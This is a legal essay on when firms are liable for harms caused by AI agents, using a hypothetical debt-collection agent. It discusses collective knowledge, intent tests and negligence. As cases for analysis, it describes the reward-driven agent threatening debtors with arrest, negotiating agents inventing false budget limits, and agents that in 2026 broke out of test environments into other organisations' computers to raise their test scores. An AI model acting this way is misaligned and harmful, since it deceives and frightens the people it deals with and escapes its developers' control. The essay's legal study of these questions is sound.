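A tester who read the two threatening transcripts knew that the agent had threatened people, and a court could attribute that knowledge to the firm without adding what other employees knew. But the tester didn't release the agent, and the manager who did may not have known about the threats. Courts are more willing to combine the manager's act with the tester's knowledge than to combine fragments of knowledge from several people. In *Science Applications*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that what individual employees knew could be enough, even if they weren't the ones who submitted the claims. The Fourth Circuit has warned that under a stricter rule, companies would set up separate offices of ignorant people to sign their certificates. These are civil cases, however, and a prosecutor would normally still need one employee who satisfied every element of the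 crime.

What aggregation adds is a reason to think that the threats were systematic. Each group could have had an innocent explanation for what it knew:

- The testers might have thought that the two threats were a glitch that somebody would fix before release.
- The complaints staff might have thought that a few debtors had misunderstood, since 30 complaints are very few beside 200,000 conversations a month.
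- The engineers might have thought that a money-only reward was safe because the testers would catch any bad behaviour.

These explanations look much weaker when the three facts are combined. The complaints suggest that nobody fixed the glitch, and because the agent was rewarded for payments, training would strengthen any threat that brought one in. Someone who knew all three facts would probably conclude that the agent would keep threatening people until the firm changed something.

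But nobody at the firm drew that conclusion. Diamantis illustrates the gap by imagining that someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add up the amounts and get $4.94. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* makes the same point about *Bank of New England*. The bank's duty to report may follow from what three employees know, but knowing of that duty is a further step that somebody has to work out. Courts that apply the doctrine attribute both the facts and such inferences to the company. They can't attribute every possible inference, because an infinite number follow from any set of facts.

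A court might reasonably say that the firm knew its agent was still threatening debtors, since that follows easily from the complaints and the test results. The estimate of 1,000 threats a month is harder to attribute to the firm, because somebody would have to combine the testers' results with another department's count of conversations.

The firm's combined knowledge also depends on the date. When the firm released the agent, there were no complaints, so that knowledge included only the two transcripts and what the engineers knew about the reward. A debtor threatened in the first week would have a weaker argument about the firm's knowledge than one threatened after the thirtieth complaint.

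Adding up what these employees knew cannot show that the firm acted with purpose, because none of them wanted the threats. Under the Massachusetts court's position, a prosecutor can use aggregated facts to prove knowledge but, oddly, not recklessness, which is less serious. The likely reason is that recklessness involves choosing to take a risk, and nobody at the firm made that choice knowing the relevant facts.

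Negligence is much easier to prove, since the claimant can argue that a reasonable firm would have compared its complaints with its test results. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit said that a company is liable for its employees' negligent acts, but several negligent acts don't combine into wrongful intent.

The doctrine also helps little when the facts are spread across two companies. The instruction in *Science Applications* covered only the employees and agents of one corporation. If a developer had trained the debt-collection agent and a separate deployer had received the complaints, neither company would have all the facts, even if the knowledge within each were fully aggregated.

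In contrast, if one employee does put the facts together, aggregation becomes unnecessary. Suppose the head of the complaints desk asks the testers whether they saw any threats, hears about the two transcripts, and then learns from an engineer how the reward works. She now knows everything in the sum, and an American court can attribute her knowledge to the firm in the ordinary way. (Whether the agent's own records of its calls count as the firm's knowledge is a different issue.)

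### When should a court add the pieces together?

Under full aggregation, a company would gain nothing by keeping employees uninformed, because it would be treated as knowing everything they collectively knew. But it would then have to collect and analyse all the information its staff came across. One federal judge, quoted by Diamantis, warned that attributing every employee's knowledge to a corporation "would likely paralyze" it.

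Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein objected in 1997 that the doctrine would convict companies of crimes that require knowledge when they were merely negligent. Suppose the debt-collection firm's testers email their results to the complaints desk, but a faulty spam filter deletes the message. Under full aggregation, the firm counts as knowing that the threats are continuing, although only the filter failed. The objection is serious because a legislature that wrote "knowingly" into a statute presumably didn't mean it to cover such a failure.

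Hagemann and Grinstein think that *Bank of New England* and the cases before it implicitly required the company to be wilfully blind. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* replies that wilful blindness means avoiding knowledge, whereas in these cases the employees already have the knowledge and nobody has combined it. Hagemann and Grinstein's reading would also make the doctrine almost redundant, because an American court can already attribute a wilfully blind employee's knowledge to her employer.

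Sarch (2024) makes a narrower proposal in *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*. He would let a court aggregate employees' knowledge only if two conditions are met. First, employees acting for the company must have culpably interfered with the proper flow of information, when someone appropriate could otherwise have learned the fact. Second, the interference must be bad enough to make the company as culpable as if somebody had known.

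Sarch imagines an oil company that sends a regulator a false statement about a plant's emissions. To make his example concrete, suppose Alice knows that the figure is right only if a certain filter was running, and Betty, on another team, knows that the filter was off. They never talk, so neither realises the figure is false. If their teams had no reason to compare notes, Sarch would not aggregate what they know. But suppose the teams usually work together, and managers are tired of paying for the legal problems they uncover. So the managers move the teams to different buildings, overload one with other work, and send confusing instructions for getting the data. Sarch would then treat the company as knowing that the figure was false.

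These managers aren't wilfully blind, because they have no particular suspicion about the emissions report. They may also escape the English offence of encouraging or assisting crime. That offence generally requires a belief that somebody will commit a crime, and a sophisticated manager may expect his staff to make false statements only by accident. If nobody knows that the statement is false, nobody commits fraud, so there is no senior manager's fraud to attribute to the company. The separate offence of failing to prevent fraud doesn't apply either, because it also requires somebody to have committed fraud.

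Sarch argued that courts could read his limited doctrine into the 2023 Act's senior-manager rule if they were willing to interpret the rule in light of Parliament's aims. Section 250 has replaced that rule but still applies only if a senior manager commits an offence, so the gap he identified remains and extends to other crimes.

Proving that the interference was culpable is difficult. A company can separate two teams because their members keep quarrelling, and Sarch accepts that it shouldn't be liable for that. He opposes extending the offences that individual managers can commit, partly because courts would have to investigate the managers' private reasons for reorganising staff. His own test seems to require a similar investigation, although only the company would face conviction. A careful manager won't leave helpful evidence, such as an email with the instruction "keep testing and complaints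 apart".

Diamantis would avoid much of that inquiry by asking how the company handles information. His "functional" test has two factors, effort and obviousness. Effort is how much work it would take the company to gather the information and make it usable. Obviousness is whether similar companies gather and process such information in similar circumstances. The less work it would take and the more obvious the information is, the more willing a court should be to conclude that the company knows it.

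On this test, the debt-collection firm probably knew that the threats were continuing. Someone could have forwarded 30 complaints to the testers in a few minutes, and well-run lenders presumably compare complaints with test results. It is harder to say what is obvious in an industry that has only just started using AI agents. If most firms never make the comparison, the obviousness factor would favour the defendant, and a common bad practice could become an excuse. The effort factor would limit this problem, because the comparison would still be easy.

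A more basic objection is that Diamantis's test looks much like negligence. It depends on what the firm could have worked out at reasonable cost, which lawyers usually call constructive knowledge. He replies that criminal law has never used "knowledge" in the philosopher's sense, and already extends the word to states of mind as blameworthy as actual knowledge, such as wilful blindness. He is right, but a wilfully blind person has at least suspected the truth. It isn't obvious that a firm with a badly designed complaints process is equally blameworthy.

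The positions come apart when we vary the reason why nobody at the firm compared the complaints with the test results. Diamantis uses similar variations in an example about an exploding pipeline. The table shows how each approach would probably answer whether the firm knew that the threats were systematic:

| Why nobody compared them | One employee must know | Full aggregation | Sarch | Diamantis |
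|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault that nobody could have discovered | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Managers thought a joint review was too expensive | No | Yes | Probably not | Depends on the cost and on what similar firms do |
| A manager closed an existing channel to limit the firm's liability | No | Yes | Yes, if culpable enough | Probably yes |

The one-employee rule gives the wrong answer in the last row, and full aggregation gives the wrong answer in the first. Sarch's limit seems better for serious crimes, because it requires something close to an attempt to evade the law and so keeps knowledge distinct from carelessness. Diamantis's test would do more to make firms share information, and is easier to defend when the penalty is civil. In the middle row, the firm looks careless, and a court can say so without claiming that the firm knew.

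### How prosecutors use the doctrine now

US federal prosecutors currently seem reluctant to rely on collective knowledge. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct and not on "collective knowledge theories". In December he and the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, went further, saying that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's. Galeotti acknowledged there may be exceptions.

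Nyquist and colleagues, of the law firm Covington & Burling, expect this to change fairly little, because courts have rarely let the doctrine decide a case that required intent. They advise companies not to relax. Prosecutors may argue that someone separated the teams deliberately, or that a company's own policies show a culpable state of mind. A later administration could reverse the policy in time to prosecute companies for what they are doing now. The policy also doesn't control how states apply their own law. In 2022 the Massachusetts Appeals Court relied on employees' collective knowledge to find probable cause that a company had knowingly violated a law against labour trafficking.

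If federal prosecutors investigated the debt-collection firm under the present policy, they would probably spend little time adding up what the three groups knew. They would look for the person who read the complaints and the person who kept the agent running, and try to find out what the first had told the second.

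## Whether the software's own aims and knowledge count

Investigators might find that no such person exists. In the debt-collection case as first described, nobody wanted the threats, and nobody who decided to keep the agent running knew how often it made them. But suppose the transcripts show that the agent threatened debtors who refused to pay, and that it stopped as soon as they agreed. If a human collector did this, a jury would probably infer that he meant to frighten people into paying, and an American court would attribute his intent to the firm.

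Courts can't attribute an AI agent's aims and knowledge to the company that uses it under the ordinary rules, because the agent isn't an employee and the law doesn't recognise it as having a state of mind. Legal scholars disagree about what courts should do instead.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should apply objective standards to software instead of looking for intent in it. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, the court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. They also argue that replacing a person with a program shouldn't lower a firm's duty of care.

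Ayres and Balkin's main argument is about why the law considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his words were. Otherwise, people might avoid saying lawful things for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin point out that this fear can't silence a program, so a program doesn't need the same protection.

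Ayres and Balkin's approach works quite well for defamation. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a politician. To succeed against a human author, she would have to prove that he knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, but nobody at the chatbot's developer has seen the statement. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product and ask whether its developer took reasonable care over the training data, filters and testing. If it didn't, the politician could recover damages without a court having to treat the chatbot as having lied.

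It works less well for crime, because the court would be punishing a person or a company rather than the program. An engineer can fear being convicted for something she never noticed. Their presumption also goes further than the authority they cite, a comment in the second Restatement of Torts. That comment requires the person to know that the consequence is at least substantially certain, but many foreseeable consequences are not that certain.

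### Intent as a way of assigning responsibility

Gervais and Nay, who see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, are more willing to call a program's conduct intentional. They think software shouldn't be a legal person, but they treat whether a court can attribute its conduct to a legal person as a separate question.

Contract law already attributes intent without examining anyone's thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes on electronic contracts similarly let a firm's software bind the firm to a deal that no human reviewed.

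Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat a program's conduct as intentional:

- how far it chooses its own methods
- whether it persists towards a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

The answer can vary between areas of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in a criminal case.

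An experiment tested the second factor by telling an AI agent to build a working web service with a login system and deliberately introducing four problems: missing software, locked files, clashing network ports, and a configuration that became corrupted halfway through. In 50 trials, with the problems in random order and of varying severity, the agent usually tried another method when a command failed and almost never just repeated it. It never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It finished the job more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild, apparently because it abandoned the broken tools and started again.

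The result is interesting but limited. If agents changed their goal 6% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 50 trials. The experiment also covered only one kind of task in a controlled environment, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge. An AI coding tool designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiment with little human guidance.

A more basic problem is that the researchers had given the agent its goal. Its persistence shows that it kept working on what they asked for, but not that it would mean any harm it did along the way. Persistence is good evidence of purpose when a person persists in the wrong itself, like a burglar who tries the front door, the back door and then a window. But if a man drives around two flooded roads and a fallen tree to reach his mother's house, and hits a cyclist on the way, his determination shows only that he wanted to get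 there. Likewise, a debt-collection agent that keeps trying new approaches is plainly organised around recovering money. To learn whether it was also trying to frighten people, we need to know what the threats contributed.

Gervais and Nay's second experiment comes closer to this. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, one agent had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. Nobody had told them to bluff, but bluffing can help a negotiator get a better price.

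Even so, Gervais and Nay use such results in criminal law as evidence about people, and don't conclude that the agents had guilty minds. A firm that lets an agent negotiate for it will find it harder to claim it didn't know that agents make things up. This seems right, although a published experiment shows awareness only in people who have read or heard about it. For everyone else, it is evidence of what they should have known.

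Their list of factors is less convincing as a test of intent. A program can be hard to explain, widely trusted and used in a hospital, and still injure a patient by accident. Those features are good reasons to demand more care from the hospital, or to make the patient's case easier to prove, but they don't distinguish a deliberate injury from a careless one.

### Software in an employee's job

Diamantis would go further and treat a firm's algorithms as part of its mind. In an Oxford Law Blogs summary of his article *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he argues that if a firm uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, a court should treat the firm as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way.

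He worries that current law encourages firms to automate too early. A firm can be liable if its traders use inside information but may escape liability if its trading algorithm does, and safe algorithms take years to build and test. Like Bathaee, he doubts that looking for a guilty programmer will usually help.

In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) sets out when an algorithm's conduct counts as the firm's own act. Companies answer for what their employees do partly because they control them and benefit from their work, and he argues that both reasons also apply to algorithms.

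Diamantis's rule compares the debt-collection firm with a call centre whose human staff make 1,000 threats a month, mostly to people who have refused to pay. A jury would easily find those threats deliberate, so under the rule the firm using the agent would also have made its threats deliberately, even if every employee was appalled to hear about them.

That would certainly remove the advantage of automating. But a pattern of behaviour reveals a person's state of mind only because we know roughly how people come to behave that way. A man who says "pay today or you'll be arrested" understands what he is saying. Ofria's programs evolved to hold back from copying themselves when he tested them, which looked like deceit although nobody had planned it.

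A pattern of behaviour can also fit more than one state of mind. If a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong refund policy, it might be comparable to staff who lied 1,000 times or to honest staff reading from a misprinted manual. A court would have to decide which comparison fits before it could say what the firm "knew", and the chatbot's behaviour alone may not be enough to decide.

Diamantis could reply that he only wants to treat firms alike, so that they don't gain by switching to software, and isn't trying to discover a hidden state of mind. That is a good argument for making the firm pay compensation, and perhaps a civil penalty, but a weaker one for convicting it of a crime of dishonesty, because the public would take the conviction to mean that somebody there had been dishonest.

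### Would the agent threaten people for nothing?

All of these proposals would be easier to assess with a clear test of what a program is aiming at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to set the fire if the money were coming anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car but doesn't intend that, since he would still set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

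In symbols, let π be the agent's policy (what it does in each situation), π′ an alternative policy, U its reward and Y the outcome. The agent intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

E means the expected, or average, value. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the inequality. Without this condition, we could add any side effect to Y and call it intended.

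To apply this to the arrest threats, suppose that each debtor owes $500. Of every 100 debtors, 20 pay whatever the agent says, 40 pay only if they fear arrest, and 40 never pay. Threatening everybody recovers an average of $300 per debtor, and politeness recovers $100. We can then guarantee each outcome in turn and see whether politeness becomes as profitable as threats:

| What we guarantee to a polite agent | Average recovered | As good as threatening? | Intended? |
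|---|---|---|---|
| The payments that threats would have produced | $300 | Yes | Yes |
| The same fear of arrest that threats would have produced | $300 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The same heart attacks that threats would have produced | $100 | No | No |

The agent counts as intending to frighten debtors but not to make them ill. We would say the same of a human collector who wanted only the money.

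The definition doesn't perfectly match a lawyer's view of intent. Under its minimality condition, the agent intends to frighten only the 40 debtors whose fear makes them pay. Frightening the 40 who never pay gains it nothing, so their fear counts as a side effect. A lawyer would say that a collector who threatens a penniless woman, hoping she has money, intends to frighten her as much as any other debtor.

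Ward and colleagues' definition of intention builds on one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner and corrects a flaw in it. If a video app's reward depends on people watching, and a viewer falls asleep with the app running, the app could intend that viewing under the older definition even though it had no influence over it. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only what it could affect according to its own model of the world.

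That model is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour. An experimenter makes an outcome certain whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get an ambulance on its way.

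The test can also give badly wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the explosive. Ward and colleagues show that the behavioural version is equivalent to the original only for an agent that always finds the best response to a change and never changes its behaviour without a gain. No real language model fully meets these conditions.

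An investigator could run a simpler experiment by testing the debt-collection agent on simulated debtors whom threats never persuade to pay. If the agent stopped threatening them, that would be good evidence that it had been using threats to get money. If it continued, the result would be harder to interpret, because a human collector who kept making threats that earned him nothing would look cruel, but a program might just be repeating what worked in training. Researchers saw something similar in the video game CoinRun, where a program had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program ignored it and ran to the end.

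Ward and colleagues' account covers only direct intent, which is close to purpose. Ashton, whose criteria they draw on, thinks algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as a side effect of something else. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) therefore gives more attention to oblique intent, which covers the near-certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), uses a Law Commission example in which a man plants a bomb on a plane. The bomb may be unreliable, but if it goes off as he wants, the passengers will almost certainly die. The paper's test is therefore whether a side effect would be nearly certain if the plan succeeded. If the agent's threat succeeds in frightening a debtor, some distress is practically certain, but a heart attack is still very unlikely.

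A formal test can therefore give a fairly sensible account of what the agent was doing, but it doesn't give a court a reason to hold anyone responsible for it. The imaginary statute on arrest threats also requires awareness that no arrest is possible, and a test of which outcomes an agent pursues doesn't establish that the agent was aware of a fact.

### The programmer's knowledge

Courts have had few chances to consider these questions, and the best-known decision looked to a human being rather than the software. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a software fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform left only the offers from B2C2's trading program. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had set an extreme fallback price for times when the program lacked market data, and it traded with another program at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and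 B2C2 sued. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for the reversal.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void or voidable for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release someone from a contract if the other side knew about the mistake. No human knew about these trades when they happened. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge because an algorithm generally does only what someone programmed it to do.

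Under the test described in WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court had to decide whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the other side would only ever accept such an offer by mistake, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered only Mr Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. The appeal court also considered everything he learned from then until the contract was made. Asia Law Network reports that the appeal court found he had no actual knowledge of a mistake.

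This approach suits a program whose rules somebody wrote. It is less clear what it means for a trained model, because no programmer wrote the rule behind the model's answers. That is still true when engineers set the model to give the same answer every time, as they often can. So the distinction in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* between deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, and ones that don't isn't quite the right one. Mr Boonen's knowledge was so informative because he had chosen the fallback price himself.

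At the debt-collection firm, the nearest equivalents are the engineers who chose the reward and the staff who kept the agent running. The longer period in *Quoine* would matter a lot here, because a court that looked only at the day the engineers finished training would miss all 30 complaints. But *Quoine* is a contract case in which constructive knowledge could count, so it is little help to a prosecutor who must prove actual knowledge.

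### What a company's systems reveal

Australian judges have shown more interest in the company's own arrangements. *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a college whose students took out government loans for its courses. Because recruiters had been signing up unsuitable people, the college called new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and it withdrew students before they owed any fees if they had never taken part. It then dropped both safeguards.

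All the judges found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* stresses that the outcome didn't depend on evidence that the decision-makers wanted students to suffer.

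Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, also relied on the legal scholar Elise Bant's idea of systems intentionality. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, argues that a company reveals its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses, so a court needn't find a guilty individual. Gordon wrote that "[s]ystems are inherently purposive". Writing for a general audience soon after the judgment, Bant (2024), in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, credited the whole High Court with this idea. Her later article more cautiously says that two other judges arguably endorsed Gordon's reasoning.

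Bant explains the idea with a recipe. If a cook says he is making a classic cake but leaves out the creamed butter and sugar and produces pancakes, he might have made a mistake. If he produces pancakes every week and never changes the method, we should conclude that he means to make pancakes. It doesn't matter whether he mixes the batter himself, uses a food processor or gets a relative to help. Bant would still let him prove that there was a genuine error, for example because the food processor broke down.

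She would treat automated tools as part of a company's system, and look at their default settings and limits for evidence of what the company wanted. In her view, code doesn't decide autonomously, so any intent belongs to the company that uses it. At the debt-collection firm, the system would include the reward based only on money, the lack of any check for threats and the ineffective complaints process. Each month that the firm kept this system and took the money would strengthen the inference that it was content to collect debts by threats.

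But one step in Bant's argument is much less persuasive for trained models. She says that a company presumably knows the critical features of a system that works, since otherwise the steps would fit together only by luck. That is a fair presumption about a recipe or a sales manual, but training can make steps fit together without anyone knowing what they are. The agent can recover money very efficiently by threatening people while the firm has no idea that it is making threats.

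The presumption therefore seems too strong on the day of release and becomes reasonable only as the firm receives evidence of the threats. *Productivity Partners* doesn't really test the presumption, because people at the college knew what the safeguards were for when they removed them. The debt-collection case would be closest to *Productivity Partners* if the firm removed a filter that had been blocking messages about arrest.

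Edelman's approach was somewhat narrower than Bant's. He spoke of systems built with the authority of senior people, while she would include practices that developed without anyone approving them. An AI agent that collects debts might learn on its own to threaten people. Edelman's approach would still cover this if "built with authority" means that senior people approved the agent, but it might not if they must have approved how the agent collected debts.

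### Can a formula measure what a firm knows?

Intent is only half of the problem, since many offences depend on knowledge. The agent's computers hold a transcript of every threat, even if nobody has read them. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could find something out. He gives each method of finding a fact a score between 0 and 1:

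Score = 1 ÷ (1 + expected time ÷ reference time) × (1 − error rate)

The company's score for that fact is the score of its best available method, and the company "knows" the fact if that score passes a threshold. The reference time and the threshold depend on the context.

Suppose the debt-collection firm could search a month of transcripts for the word "arrest" and check the results in 10 minutes. The search misses 5% of what it should find, and the check is wrong 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, the total error rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. With a reference time of one hour, the score is about 0.80. If people read 200,000 transcripts at a minute each, it would take over 3,300 hours and the score would be close to zero.

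This resembles the effort factor in Diamantis's test of corporate knowledge. But the answer depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose. The firm scores 0.47 with a reference time of 10 minutes and 0.92 with a reference time of a day. If the threshold were 0.75, the same firm would be ignorant in the first case and knowledgeable in the second. Perrier leaves grounding the thresholds in regulators' practice to future research. He also simulates two companies with different search systems, but he designed the simulation to produce clearly different results, so it illustrates the metric without testing it.

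He does separate the legal categories. A company has actual knowledge only if it has run a sufficiently reliable search, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids an easy and reliable search for something it thinks highly probable, and reckless if it relies on a method it knows is unreliable. So a high score for a search that the debt-collection firm never ran would show what the firm should have known, which is close to negligence.

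A further difficulty appears in one of Perrier's own examples, where a manufacturer runs a reliable check on whether its medical device meets a safety limit and finds that it doesn't. Perrier says the result is a low score, meaning that the claim of safety is false. But his formula contains only time and error, so a quick and accurate check should score highly whether the device passes or fails. The score measures how well the company can find an answer, so a court would need to know separately what the answer was.

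The metric could also reward bad record-keeping, because a firm that made its transcripts unsearchable would lower its score. Perrier would reply that persistently low scores on important risks are evidence of negligence. That is sensible, but it would let the firm replace a finding of knowledge with a less serious finding of negligence.

### Facts inside a model

Transcripts are at least written in words. The agent's tendency to threaten people is also encoded in its weights, which are numbers, so in one sense the firm has had that information since training ended.

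It would be odd to say that a firm knows something merely because its language model could state it. A company that owns a law library doesn't know everything in the books, and a book is much easier to read than a model's weights. Perrier draws on the philosophical theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook can form part of someone's memory if he relies on it in the right way. But a notebook keeps what its owner wrote, whereas a language model can produce true and false statements about the same subject with equal fluency, so not everything it could produce should count as something its owner believes.

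The firm can still find out about the threats by counting them, so unreadable weights are no excuse for failing to test.

The case is harder when the agent uses a fact about a particular person. Suppose a debtor tells the agent that she has a weak heart, and the agent records this and threatens her ten minutes later. A similar warning made the collectors' alleged conduct in *George v. Jordan Marsh* look much worse. Here the information affected what the firm's software did next, but no employee saw it. Under ordinary attribution the firm therefore didn't know about her heart, but under Diamantis's rule it did, because a human collector in the same job would have known.

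Diamantis has the stronger argument in a civil case. The firm assigned the agent to listen to debtors, and a debtor who tells the firm's only representative about her heart condition has done all she reasonably can. It would be unfair to count her warning only if a human had answered the phone.

The same reasoning becomes less attractive when a program handles millions of conversations on every subject. In the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned. If the firm were treated as knowing everything ChatGPT had processed, it would be treated as knowing every secret any user had typed. A narrower rule might count information the software processed as the firm's knowledge only if the firm had assigned the software to receive or detect it. A warning from a program built to flag planned violence would then count even if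 nobody read it, but an unflagged message wouldn't count merely because the chatbot had answered it.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents left developers' test environments and entered other organisations' computers. In the incident Hilbert describes, the agent was trying to get a higher test score. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime in most countries, but the offence usually requires a particular state of mind. The main American statute requires intentional or knowing access without authorisation. In England, the person must intend to get access and know that it is unauthorised.

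Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can carry out a prohibited act, such as accessing a protected computer, but can't have the *mens rea*. They propose using its goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, then tracing its conduct back to the people who shaped it. By Ward and colleagues' test, an agent that broke in to raise its score intended the access, because it would have had no use for the break-in if the score had been guaranteed. But tracing the conduct back leads to testers who, on Hilbert's account, don't seem to have wanted the break-in.

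When a person commits a crime through an innocent agent, for instance by getting a child to carry stolen goods, an older doctrine treats him as if he had committed it himself. The doctrine applies only if there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers a user who gives an AI agent a lawful task, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. He concludes that there may be nobody to hold responsible under existing law.

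Diamantis's approach doesn't give a clear answer either. If a firm's employees had broken into another company's computers to do better at a task the firm had set, his rule would favour a finding of intent. But he attributes an algorithm's conduct to a firm because the firm controls the algorithm and benefits from it. In these incidents the developer had lost control, at least for a while, and a test score the agent got by breaking in is useless for judging how capable the agent is.

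Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the testers had taken reasonable care. That is a sensible question for a civil claim, but a criminal court can't read "intentionally" as "unreasonably" without rewriting the statute. Krook suggests new offences, including one for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. That offence would need an exception for safety tests like the one Hilbert describes.

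If a developer repeats the test with the same precautions after a first incident, it can hardly deny that it knew of the risk, and a claimant could fairly call it reckless. But being reckless about whether an agent will get out is not the same as intending to access a particular computer without permission. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could make it a crime to create certain unjustifiable risks by deploying AI systems, whether or not any harm follows. If such an offence also covered testing, the prosecutor would have to prove what the testers knew about their precautions, but not what the agent was trying to do.

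## Foreseeability in negligence when the exact failure could not be predicted

Unlike a prosecutor, a debtor who sues for negligence doesn't have to show that anyone at the debt-collection firm wanted the threats or knew about them, only that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have. But a reasonable firm guards only against harm it can expect, so her claim depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the firm's place would have expected this kind of harm. If the AI agent did something that surprised its own engineers, the firm can argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

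The strength of a defence that the harm was unforeseeable depends largely on how a court describes the harm. A court could accurately describe the same phone call as "the agent threatened a debtor with arrest" or "the agent mistreated a debtor", and the mistreatment is much easier to foresee.

### Who decides, and how precisely they describe the harm

An American negligence claim has five elements: duty of care, breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate cause (a close enough link between the carelessness and the injury) and injury. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause.

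The judge decides whether there was a duty, and if there wasn't, the case ends before a jury considers it. The classic example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. A majority of New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted that the guard's act would hurt her. The dissenting judges thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, as part of proximate cause.

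The states still disagree about this. According to Abungu, Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty, while those in Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. A 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi found that most state courts asked whether the particular claimant's injury or risk was foreseeable. Only a handful consistently asked whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm.

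The jury normally decides breach by considering how likely and how serious the harm looked and what precautions were available. To find breach, most courts don't require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Cardi imagines two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk. The jury is also supposed to ignore hindsight and consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

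The jury usually decides proximate cause too, by asking whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". It pays more attention to what happened to the particular claimant than it does when deciding breach. She may lose if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if it came about through a bizarre chain of events, or if she was outside the group of people at risk. Some courts have been generous to claimants. In 1938 a New York court held that a bystander's death was foreseeable after a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell on the bystander while people were removing the taxi.

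| Stage | Who decides | Question in the debt-collection case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Should the firm have expected its agent to injure debtors? |
| Breach | Jury | Did it take reasonable precautions, given how likely and serious that harm looked? |
| Proximate cause | Jury | Is a heart attack after a threat the general kind of harm it should have guarded against? |

### What the firm should have expected

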